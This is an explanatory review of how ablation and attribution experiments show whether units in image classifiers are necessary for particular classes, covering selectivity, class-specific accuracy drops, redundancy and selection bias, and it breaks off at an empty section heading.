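# Ablation and attribution as evidence that neurons are necessary for a class in image classifiers

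## What it means for a neuron to be necessary for a class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and consist of many small computing elements called neurons. Some neurons respond mainly to recognisable things such as snow, beds or dogs' heads, and researchers want to know whether the network needs those neurons to recognise particular classes. Their evidence comes mainly from ablation, which disables neurons in a trained network and measures what the network loses, and attribution, which computes how much each neuron contributed to the network's output for a class. "Need" can mean several different things, and what either method can establish depends on which is meant.

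### Units, layers and class scores

A classifier processes an image in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the usual design, in which the image passes through banks of convolutional filters and then through fully connected layers to produce a class label. A convolutional filter is a small pattern of weights that the network slides across the filter's input, computing how well the pattern matches at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's feature map. A neuron in a fully connected layer instead combines the whole output of the previous layer into one number.

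"Unit" here means a single neuron or a whole feature map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each a 14-by-14 grid. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. Setting one weight to zero removes only one connection and leaves the rest of the filter intact, so the paper's results do not carry over to whole units.

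The final layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes k. Softmax doesn't change which class ranks highest, so accuracy is the same before and after it. But it can change a unit's apparent influence on a class, because each probability depends on every class's score. For example, the probability of "ski resort" can fall because the score for "mountain" rose, even if the ski-resort score did not change.

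### Disabling parts of a trained network

"Ablation study" has two meanings in machine learning. Often it means a test of a method's design, in which researchers leave out one component, usually retrain the system, and compare results to see whether the component helps. The other meaning comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabling units in trained networks and then testing the networks again. Bau (2021) uses the word both ways in his doctoral thesis. In one chapter he sets units of a trained image generator to zero, and in the next he removes steps from his own method for reconstructing photographs with such a generator, to see what each step adds. Only damage to an already trained network provides evidence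 about whether a unit is necessary to that network, so "ablation" has that meaning from here on.

Ablating a unit means fixing its output at a value that does not depend on the image. Bau and colleagues force the output to zero. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set the unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant that the unit adds to its input) to zero, which has the same effect in a plain network. If they zeroed only the weights, the unit would still send a constant to the next layer.

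The basic measure of harm is the class accuracy drop. Write A_c for the share of test images of class c that the intact network labels correctly, and A_c(S) for the share it labels correctly once a set of units S is ablated. Then

D_c(S) = A_c − A_c(S),

and a positive value means harm. Zhou and colleagues measured the drop class by class because an average over all classes can hide it. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier that they trained to tell apart 365 kinds of place, one unit responds to beds. Ablating it moved overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The test set has equally many images of each class, so the overall drop is the plain average of 365 class drops, and those two large losses together add only about a tenth of a point to it.

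D_c(S) can also be negative. When Meyes and colleagues ablated one unit of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on one of the ten digits rose by 5.7.

### A claim with five parts

The claim "the bed unit is necessary for bedrooms" can't be tested until we specify the units, the class, the network, a tolerance and a value to replace the units' output. The full claim is then that this network can no longer recognise the class when those units are fixed at that value. The tolerance is how bad performance must get before the network counts as unable to recognise the class.

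The claim has to name a set of units because whether a set is necessary does not follow from whether each of its members is. If two units do the same job, the network may still recognize the class without either one but not without both. A large enough set is trivially necessary, because fixing every unit in one layer of VGG-16 at a constant value makes the output the same for all images. The claim is therefore interesting only for fairly small sets.

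In practice, "the class" means a set of test images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, cautions that a feature may be necessary under the tested conditions even though another feature would compensate for its loss on different data. The network also has to be named, because two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different individual units.

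Whether a set of units counts as necessary for a class depends on how much accuracy the network must lose without them, as an experiment by Bau and colleagues shows. They measured how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Removing the four units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the class lowered the score to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%. If the score must fall to within five points of chance, the twenty units are necessary but the four are not. If a loss of ten points is enough, both sets are necessary. Neither threshold is wrong, but a claim of necessity is incomplete unless the study states which threshold it uses.

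Ablation commonly replaces a neuron's output with zero, but there is no general reason to think zero is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and lists alternatives, including the unit's average output.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with necessity

Sufficiency is the nearest neighbour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines the two side by side: a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Bau and colleagues tested both. When they removed the other 492 units of the layer and kept the top twenty, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. So those twenty units come close to being sufficient, among the units of that layer,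 as well as necessary. (Accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%, so they were sufficient for very little else.)

A group of units can be sufficient for recognising a class without being necessary for it, as when either of two groups can recognise ski resorts alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against confusing the two properties. It describes researchers who show that intervening on some components changes a network's behaviour and then call those components *the* mechanism, although other pathways might have worked equally well.

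Being useful for a class is a weaker property than being necessary for it. A unit may raise the ski-resort score on every picture of a ski resort and still cause no drop in class accuracy when ablated, because the score remains higher than that of any other class.

Class selectivity concerns something else again, namely how a unit responds. Zhou and colleagues compute it for a unit and a class as

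(mean output on the class − mean output on the other classes) / (mean output on the class + mean output on the other classes).

A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5 for bedrooms. The formula doesn't measure whether later layers use the unit's output. Similarly, a unit can detect something without the network using that information. Bau and colleagues found a unit in VGG-16 whose peak output, compared with a simple threshold, distinguished pictures of aeroplanes from other pictures with 85.6% balanced accuracy, though no training label mentioned aeroplanes. This is good evidence that the unit carries information about aeroplanes, but we need an ablation to find out whether the network needs the unit to recognise a runway.

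Necessity for a class also differs from necessity for the label on one image. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, distinguish local methods, which interpret a neuron on a particular example, from global ones, which accumulate statistics over many, and note that a local result may not reflect the neuron's wider role. A unit is necessary for the label on a single image if the label would have been different without it, which is easy to check by running the classifier on the image with and without the unit. But the class accuracy drop, D_c(S), is a net figure. If ablation makes the labels of ten bedroom images wrong and corrects those of ten others, D_c(S) is zero, even though the unit was necessary for ten correct labels.

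Finally, a network that needs a unit may be able to learn to function without it. Meyes and colleagues ablated up to 80% of the filters in single layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then retrained the network. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round of training. Other units had taken over their function, which shows that the task did not require those filters, even though the original network relied on them. Chen and colleagues likewise report the accuracy lost on removal and the accuracy still missing after retraining as separate kinds of importance. Unless otherwise stated, "necessary" here means necessary to the network without retraining.

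### Two ways to score recognition

The word "recognise" is also ambiguous. D_c(S) is based on the share of class-c images that the network labels correctly. The ski-resort figures use balanced accuracy, which treats the task as a yes-or-no question (is this class c or not?) and averages the share of class-c images accepted with the share of other images rejected. A network that can no longer tell the class from the rest scores 50% on this measure.

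Suppose a test set has 100 ski resorts and 100 other scenes, and the network answers "ski resort" when that class has the highest score. On the ski resorts, the ski-resort score leads the next-highest score by more than 2 on 50 images and by less than 2 on 40, and another class scores higher on the remaining 10. On the other scenes, the ski-resort score leads by less than 2 on 10 images, and another class scores higher on the remaining 90. Suppose also that ablating one unit lowers the ski-resort score by exactly 2 on every image.

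| | Intact network | After ablation, same cut-off | After ablation, cut-off lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resorts accepted | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other scenes wrongly accepted | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The class accuracy drop is 40 points, but the network can still tell the classes apart as well as before. The images stay in the same order, from most to least like a ski resort, and lowering the cut-off restores every answer. Removing a unit could have this effect if the unit sends the same value to the ski-resort score for every image. Such a unit carries no information about the image, and replacing its output with its average would have produced no drop.

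The share of correct labels can also mislead in the opposite direction. If an experimenter holds a whole layer's activations constant, so that every image gets the same label, the class with that label scores 100% and its accuracy drop is negative. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the chance level, which is appropriate because the network no longer distinguishes that class from the others.

Balanced accuracy is the better guide to lost information, but the table shows that a uniform fall in the score leaves it unchanged only if the cut-off can move. With a fixed cut-off, a network that accepted 7% of ski resorts and no other scenes would have a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, the figure Bau and colleagues report for ski resorts, yet it might still rank the images quite well. The 53.5% could therefore reflect lost information or only lower scores. The labels are less reliable in either case, but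 the difference matters to someone asking where the network keeps its information about ski resorts.

### Changed networks and intact ones

Attribution scores a unit without removing it. The score is a number that represents the unit's share of the network's output for a class, or its influence on that output. Most methods compute it from the unit's activity and from gradients, which measure how fast the class score changes as the unit's output changes. Sajjad and colleagues put ablation and attribution in the same family because both tie units to the network's predictions, but ablation results come from a changed network, while most attribution scores describe the intact network that people use. The loss in performance after ablation is observed directly, but part of it may arise because the network never learned to run in that condition. As evidence of necessity, an attribution score is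 a prediction about what would happen without the unit, and checking that prediction requires removing the unit.

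## Evidence from removing one unit at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs a unit is to remove it, leave everything else alone and count the new mistakes. Physiologists were already using this method on brains in the nineteenth century. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, describes an early dispute over the location of the primary visual cortex. In England, Ferrier removed part of the parietal lobe from monkeys, saw them stare blankly and run into objects, and concluded that the visual cortex was there. Munk, in Berlin, correctly argued that blindness followed damage to the occipital lobe instead. Settling the dispute required better tests of the animals' behaviour, and Wurtz thinks that measuring behaviour is at least as important as placing the lesion correctly.

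Recording from a neuron shows only that its activity accompanies some behaviour, so neuroscientists use damage to test whether the behaviour depends on that neuron. Silencing a single neuron is technically difficult, as Barrett and colleagues note, and brains also recover from damage. In the experiments that Wurtz reviews, monkeys that had lost part of the visual cortex could again detect spots of light within a month or two, because other pathways took over. In an artificial network, by contrast, the experimenter can remove exactly one unit, test the network on thousands of images and then put the unit back, and the rest of the network stays the same unless someone retrains it.

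The experimenter fixes one unit's output, usually at zero, runs a set of validation images (images the network did not see in training) through the network, and records the accuracy overall and on each class. The experimenter then restores the unit and repeats the test with the next one. The results form a table with a row for every unit and a column for every class, and each cell holds the drop in that class's accuracy when that unit is removed. For the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 365 classes of place, the table has 93,440 cells. With 200 validation images per class, filling it takes nearly 19 million classifications.

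In this table, the average of a row is the unit's effect on overall accuracy (if the classes are equally large), and the largest entry is the most harm that removing the unit does to any class. The largest entries in a column identify the units that matter most to one class. Bau and colleagues looked for these units for the ski resort class in VGG-16 and found that the top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The best-known disagreement about single units arises largely because some researchers use the average of a row and others use its largest entry.

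### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether units with a strong preference for one class matter more than other units. They studied three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They ablated units by setting their output to zero, after finding that replacing it with the mean did more damage.

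They measured each unit's preference by calculating its class selectivity index for the class that produced its highest average output. For a feature map, they first averaged the output over all its positions. Hidden units in these networks never have a negative output, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. Zhou and colleagues later used the same index.

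They measured a unit's importance by how much the network's loss on test images rose after ablation. Training reduces this loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between selectivity and importance, which is +1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

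Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that a network may not need individually selective units to perform well. They also raised the possibility that such units are harmful. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a less technical account, that "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats, are no more important than neurons with confusing responses. They acknowledged that their index concerns whole classes and that they did not test units selective for features such as a texture or a part of an object.

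The correlation of −0.428 pools units from every layer. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth, while ablations do more harm in early layers. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity were unrelated to importance within each layer. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) explain in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that pooling two groups that differ on both variables can create a correlation that exists in neither group.

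Pooling units from different layers can reverse the relationship between selectivity and the accuracy drop. Suppose that three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and cause accuracy drops of 5, 6 and 7 points when removed, while three units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and cause drops of 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation is +1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units.

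Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found such a reversal in small fully connected networks. They ranked units by a related measure of selectivity and progressively removed them in that order. When they ranked all the layers together, selectivity poorly predicted how much harm removal did, as Morcos and colleagues had reported. Within single layers, removing highly selective units generally did more harm than removing random ones if the network used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The relationship was weak in networks with a different activation function and in those trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales activity during training.

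Pooling explains only part of the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each layer, and found that early layers drove most of the negative relationship while later layers showed none. Pooling cannot explain a negative relationship that remains within the early layers. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalization, one of the conditions in which Amjad and colleagues found a weak relationship.

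The selectivity index may also not measure what people take it to measure. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined in the last hidden layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet scored above 0.9. One unit in the layer before scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies, meaning its average output on them was 24 times its average on everything else. Yet it gave no output for 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs. Butterflies were a tiny share of the roughly 720,000 images, and even at the threshold that best separated them from the rest, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

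A high index means that two averages are far apart, but the unit may still be a bad detector. Some of the "highly selective" units that had no effect when ablated may have been bad detectors. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class, so the index is probably not the main reason for their finding.

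### Losses in single classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations with AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and looked at each class separately. They agreed that selectivity doesn't predict the loss of overall accuracy. Besides the bed unit, which cost youth hostels 23 points and bedrooms 15 but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2, they found many others with this pattern. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls cost the waterfall class 50 points and also damaged fountains and hot springs. No unit in the last convolutional layer reduced overall accuracy by as much as one point, but more than half of the units reduced accuracy on some class by more than ten. (Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, which did much greater damage to single classes.)

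Zhou and colleagues record an accuracy drop as a negative number, so a class that loses 20 points has a drop of −20. Their negative correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop therefore means that removing a more selective unit does more harm to the class it affects most. Their positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop means that removing a more selective unit does less overall harm, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. Both signs would be reversed with D_c, where positive numbers mean harm.

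The two papers are compatible because average accuracy across classes favours units that help a little with every class, while a selective unit is likely to help a lot with only a few. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 365 classes by 23 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points. A second unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by one point also lowers overall accuracy by one point, so it appears about sixteen times as important.

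However, this explanation works less well for the two correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported as numbers, which are for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has only ten classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Averaging still favours general units in these networks, but it can't hide a large loss in one class. It is a much better explanation for networks trained on ImageNet or on places.

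Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original paper, replied that even for the largest class drop, the correlation with selectivity is only about −0.22 (the minus sign again means more harm). They wrote that some highly selective units were critical for a class and many were unimportant. A rank correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, so this is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a substitute for ablation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the large drops themselves. The disagreement hasn't produced a single accepted measure of importance. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the two studies as using different proxies for it.

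The class that loses accuracy may also not be the class that the unit prefers. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this point about the results of Zhou and colleagues, and add that gains in other classes can offset the losses. For the bed unit, at least, such gains explain little of why the overall change is small. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is about 73 points summed over 365 classes, give or take 36 for rounding, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them.

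Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's responses predict which class suffers most when that unit is removed. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, fitted a simple statistical model to the units of three copies, and tested it on the units of the other two. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the model correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity is therefore quite informative about which class will suffer most, but it's a weak guide to how severe the damage will be.

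A class-specific loss alone does not establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that units specialise in subsets of classes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled single transistors in a simulation of an old games processor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but some transistors were necessary for only one game. Calling one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a given game happens to depend on some of them. Similarly, removing the bed unit reduces accuracy most for the youth hostel class, but the images that activate the unit suggest that it detects beds, which youth hostels happen to contain. Ablation shows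 that the class depends on the unit, but researchers need other evidence to say what the unit does.

### Different networks, different units

Meyes and colleagues studied a network that classifies handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and has only 20 units in its first hidden layer. The network is small enough that removing a single unit can do severe damage. The effects of removing four of these units, one at a time, illustrate both general and class-specific damage in the same layer.

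| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Digits most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9, each by more than 80 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | 1, far more than any other |
| 6 | 1.4 | none strongly |

The network needs both unit 19 and unit 12 to recognise the digit 1. Removing unit 19 impairs recognition of almost no other digit, so it looks like the unit for 1. Unit 12 is just as necessary for three other digits, so a search limited to units that serve one class would miss it.

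To see whether such patterns vary between networks, Meyes and colleagues trained twenty more copies from different random starting weights. In each copy they removed the 20 first-layer units one at a time, and for every digit they calculated the standard deviation of the 20 accuracy drops. The larger this value, the more unevenly the digit depends on the units. On average over the twenty copies, the digits 1 and 4 had much larger values than the digit 2. But individual copies departed from this ranking, and a digit that depended mainly on a few units in some copies depended more evenly on the units in others.

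So part of the pattern seems to come from the task and part from chance events in training. If digit 1 depends on a few units in one network, the same might well be true in another copy of the network, though not reliably, and the units would be different. The prediction experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits with this, because the relation between a unit's responses and the class it supports carried over to new networks.

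The damage also differs greatly between networks. Removing unit 12 caused a loss of more than 80 points on one digit, which makes the unit necessary for that digit by almost any tolerance. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the worst single loss was 50 points and a typical unit's worst loss was far smaller, so most of those units are necessary only if a small drop is enough to count. Amjad and colleagues argue that single ablations often do little because networks have more units than they need, with several carrying the same information. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the unit was unused.

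### How far to trust the largest drop

The largest drop in accuracy over all classes can be statistically unreliable, especially when classes have few test images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a drop of ten points is a net loss of five images. An ablated network gives the same answers every time, so repeating the test on these images would show the same loss. A new set of 50 might not, because the original images may have been unusually close to the boundary between two classes.

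The uncertainty is tolerable for one class chosen in advance, but it becomes a bias when the researcher examines 1,000 classes and reports the one with the largest drop in accuracy. By chance, some classes will lose a few correct classifications and others will gain a few, and the reported class will always come from the first group.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that removing a unit does no systematic harm to any class but changes some borderline answers. Each image has a 2% chance of going from right to wrong and a 2% chance of going from wrong to right, so the expected drop in accuracy is zero for every class. A class of 50 images has only about a 0.15% chance of a net loss of five or more correct answers. Across 1,000 such classes, however, the chance that at least one loses that many is about 77%, so roughly three out of four harmless units would appear to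 lower some class's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

The finding that more than half of the units exceed ten points is much more reliable than this suggests, because it comes from the network trained on places, which has 365 classes with 200 validation images each, so ten points is 20 images. Under the same assumptions, the worst class would typically lose about four points by chance. For chance alone to bring the typical maximum close to ten points, about a tenth of all images would have to change from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, which is a lot for removing one unit out of 256. Removing the bed unit reduces the number of youth hostel images classified correctly by 46 out of 200, and removing the waterfall unit reduces the number for waterfalls by 100, and neither drop is plausibly noise. The exact sizes may still be somewhat inflated, and drops of only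 a few points are weak evidence of a real effect.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control that bears on this, although they designed it to answer a different question. They wanted to know whether units are special, or whether removing any single direction from a layer's activity would hurt some class just as much. If x is the list of a layer's outputs at one position in the image, ablating a unit replaces x with

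x − (x · e)e,

where e has a 1 in the unit's place and zeros elsewhere. The control replaces e with a random direction r of length 1, which contains a little of every unit. In practice they rotated the layer's outputs at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back. Rotating there and back without the zero changes nothing, so any harm comes from losing the direction.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and in the late layers of ResNet18, ablating units produced larger worst-class drops than ablating random directions. Both sets of figures are maxima over the same number of classes, measured on the same images, so the upward bias from taking a maximum affects both and can't easily explain the whole gap. The control is imperfect, though, because the bias grows with the number of answers that an ablation changes. Removing a unit did slightly more overall harm than removing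 a random direction, so unit ablations may have changed more answers, which would make their maxima noisier.

A cleaner remedy is to find each unit's worst-affected class with one set of images and measure the drop with another. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against "double dipping", using the same data to select an effect and to measure it. Zhou and colleagues used images held out from training, which guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples. But they picked the worst-affected class and measured its loss on the same images, so the selection bias remains. With separate sets, the harmless units in the model above would show an average drop of zero. Splitting 50 images per class leaves only 25 for each step, so the individual estimates would be noisier but no longer biased.

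Bau and colleagues applied this separation to the related problem of choosing units for a class. They ranked units by how much removing each one reduced ski-resort accuracy on the training images, then removed the top-ranked units and measured the effect on validation images. Places has 1.6 million training images, so the ranking is less affected by chance, and any chance effects that remain can't inflate the reported loss.

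## Evidence from removing groups of units, and the problem of redundancy

When removing a unit has almost no effect, either the network uses that unit little or other units compensate for its loss. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these cases, as two small circuits illustrate. Each circuit has two units, a and b, which both output 1 on a picture of the class. Circuit A outputs min(1, a + b), so one active unit is enough. In Circuit B, which outputs max(0, a + b − 1), both units must be active.

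| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after removing a | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing b | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The interaction in the last row is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

I(a, b) = D({a, b}) − D({a}) − D({b}).

Here D is the drop in the circuit's output, but it can also be the drop in class accuracy. The interaction is zero if the combined drop equals the sum of the two separate drops.

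In Circuit A, neither unit is necessary but the pair is. So even if removing one unit has no effect, the class may still need a group that contains it. In Circuit B, each unit is necessary, and the drops from removing each unit alone add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1. Adding up the drops from single units can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing the whole group.

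Two units can have a positive interaction even if they detect different things. Suppose that the ski-resort score leads by 3 on some picture, and that a snow unit and a tree unit each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing only one of them leaves a lead of 1, so the label is still right, but removing both leaves the score trailing by 1, so the label is wrong. Each unit can make up for the loss of the other. When accuracy is the measure, redundancy therefore includes any evidence for the class beyond what is needed to get the label right.

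Real networks do behave like Circuit A. Amjad and colleagues cite the small digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied, in which removing two units together often did more harm than the two single removals combined.

### Removing the most harmful units together

Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of units that matter to a class by removing units greedily. For each class of place, they first removed the unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer whose loss lowered the class's accuracy most. They then repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit's loss lowered it most, with the earlier units still gone. On average, removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made a negligible difference.

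Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the units and measured the accuracy loss on the same validation images, and the resulting bias accumulates when units are removed in groups. If removing any one of 256 harmless units flips 2% of a class's answers, in either direction, then removing the worst five together would seem to lower accuracy by roughly 15 points for a class of 200 images. The random groups do not correct for this bias, because they were not selected for their effect. Some of the 28 points may therefore be due to chance, though probably not most of them.

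Bau and colleagues avoided the problem in their ski-resort experiment because they used the training images to rank the 512 units by the effect of removing each one alone, and separate validation images to measure the effect of removing groups.

| Units removed from the layer | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
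| Top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing twenty units, 4% of the layer, brought ski-resort recognition close to chance and hardly changed overall accuracy. But those units also serve other classes. The overall loss of 0.7 points amounts to about 255 points summed over 365 equally large classes, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those. This makes sense because the leading units in the group detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes.

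The second and third rows test necessity and the last row tests sufficiency, and each test rules out a possibility that the other leaves open. If the rest of the layer had contained a second group that could recognise ski resorts, removing the top twenty units would have done little harm. If the network had needed a hundred units to act together, as Circuit B needs its two, removing the top twenty would still have done great harm, but keeping only those twenty would not have preserved 77.7%. Together, the results show that one small group of units provides most of what the layer contributes to this class.

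Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes, choosing the top twenty units separately for each. Removing those twenty left an average single-class accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. For ski resorts, they also found that removing some of the least important units could raise accuracy slightly.

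Units can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, and the clearest recent example comes from text. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell human writing from machine writing using the internal activity of BERT, a language model. Classifiers that used all 9,216 of BERT's values reached between 90.5% and 98.8% accuracy, depending on which system had produced the machine text. Accuracy was still between 86.5% and 97.2% with only the 45 to 62 values that their selection procedure picked most consistently. But accuracy also stayed largely intact when they replaced those selected values with their averages in the full classifier, so the remaining values were enough for the task too. Bau and colleagues could not have ruled out the same situation if they had only kept their twenty units and never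 removed them.

Their method can miss redundant units because it ranks units by single removals. Two perfect duplicates would both rank near the bottom, as a and b would in Circuit A. Removing the top twenty units brought accuracy near chance, so any duplicates ranked lower were evidently not enough for the network to recognize the class. But a smaller group that mixes high-ranked and low-ranked units might have the same effect.

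### Choosing groups by what their units respond to

Experimenters can also choose a group from the units' responses alone, then remove it and test what the network loses. Amjad and colleagues removed units progressively within each layer, starting from either the most or the least informative, and averaged the results over dozens of networks with different starting weights. They measured accuracy over all ten classes of each dataset, so their results concern the task as a whole.

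Amjad and colleagues found that the third and fourth hidden layers of their CIFAR-10 networks responded very differently to the removal of units. The third layer has 250 units, but only about 70 were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the inactive units had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, which has 500 units, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network stopped working, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

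The fourth layer is a large version of Circuit A. Removing only the 100 sufficient units would not have disabled the network. The gap between 100 and 250 roughly indicates how much redundancy the layer has, which removing units one at a time would not have revealed.

Rankings by information fail in a different way from rankings by ablation. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each on or off at random, in a two-class task where the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, so both would rank last, although together they determine it completely. Ablation does detect these units, because fixing either one at zero reduces the network's accuracy to 50%. Removing both is no worse than removing one, so the interaction is −50 points, with the same sign as in Circuit B. When two units are duplicates, an information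 ranking puts both near the top, but removing one at a time detects neither.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed groups of units from a version of AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. They trained a simple classifier on the network's output to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a separate set of pictures to identify the units in each layer that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then set all the units in one of these groups to zero, across all layers, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-ranked.

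When Prince and colleagues removed the network's face units, it lost 53.2 points on the ten classes that suffered most, whereas removing its scene units produced a gain of 2.4 points on the same classes. They used one set of images to identify the ten classes and another to measure the losses, so the 53.2-point figure is free of the usual selection bias. When they removed random groups of the same size, the damage no longer varied meaningfully from class to class.

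ImageNet has no class for faces, but the classes that depended on the face units included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Across all 1,000 classes, the more strongly a class activated a group, the more accuracy it tended to lose when the group was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy. Activity predicted fairly well how much a class depended on a group, perhaps because removing every unit with similar responses also removes the units most likely to compensate for one another's loss.

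The groups were large, though. In one late layer, more than a third of the units were selective for one of the four kinds of picture, and each lesion removed units from many layers at once. Finding that a large group is necessary is a weaker result than Bau and colleagues' finding that twenty units are. Prince and colleagues also tried removing only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces. The correlation between activity and damage was nearly as strong, at −0.54, but a correlation doesn't measure how severe the damage was.

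Newer and larger models show similar dissociations. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues built a model of sight, hearing and language in which units with similar responses lie close together, as they do in the brain. Suppressing face-selective units in the visual part of the model badly impaired its identification of faces but had little effect on its identification of bodies, scenes and objects.

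### Why nobody can test every group

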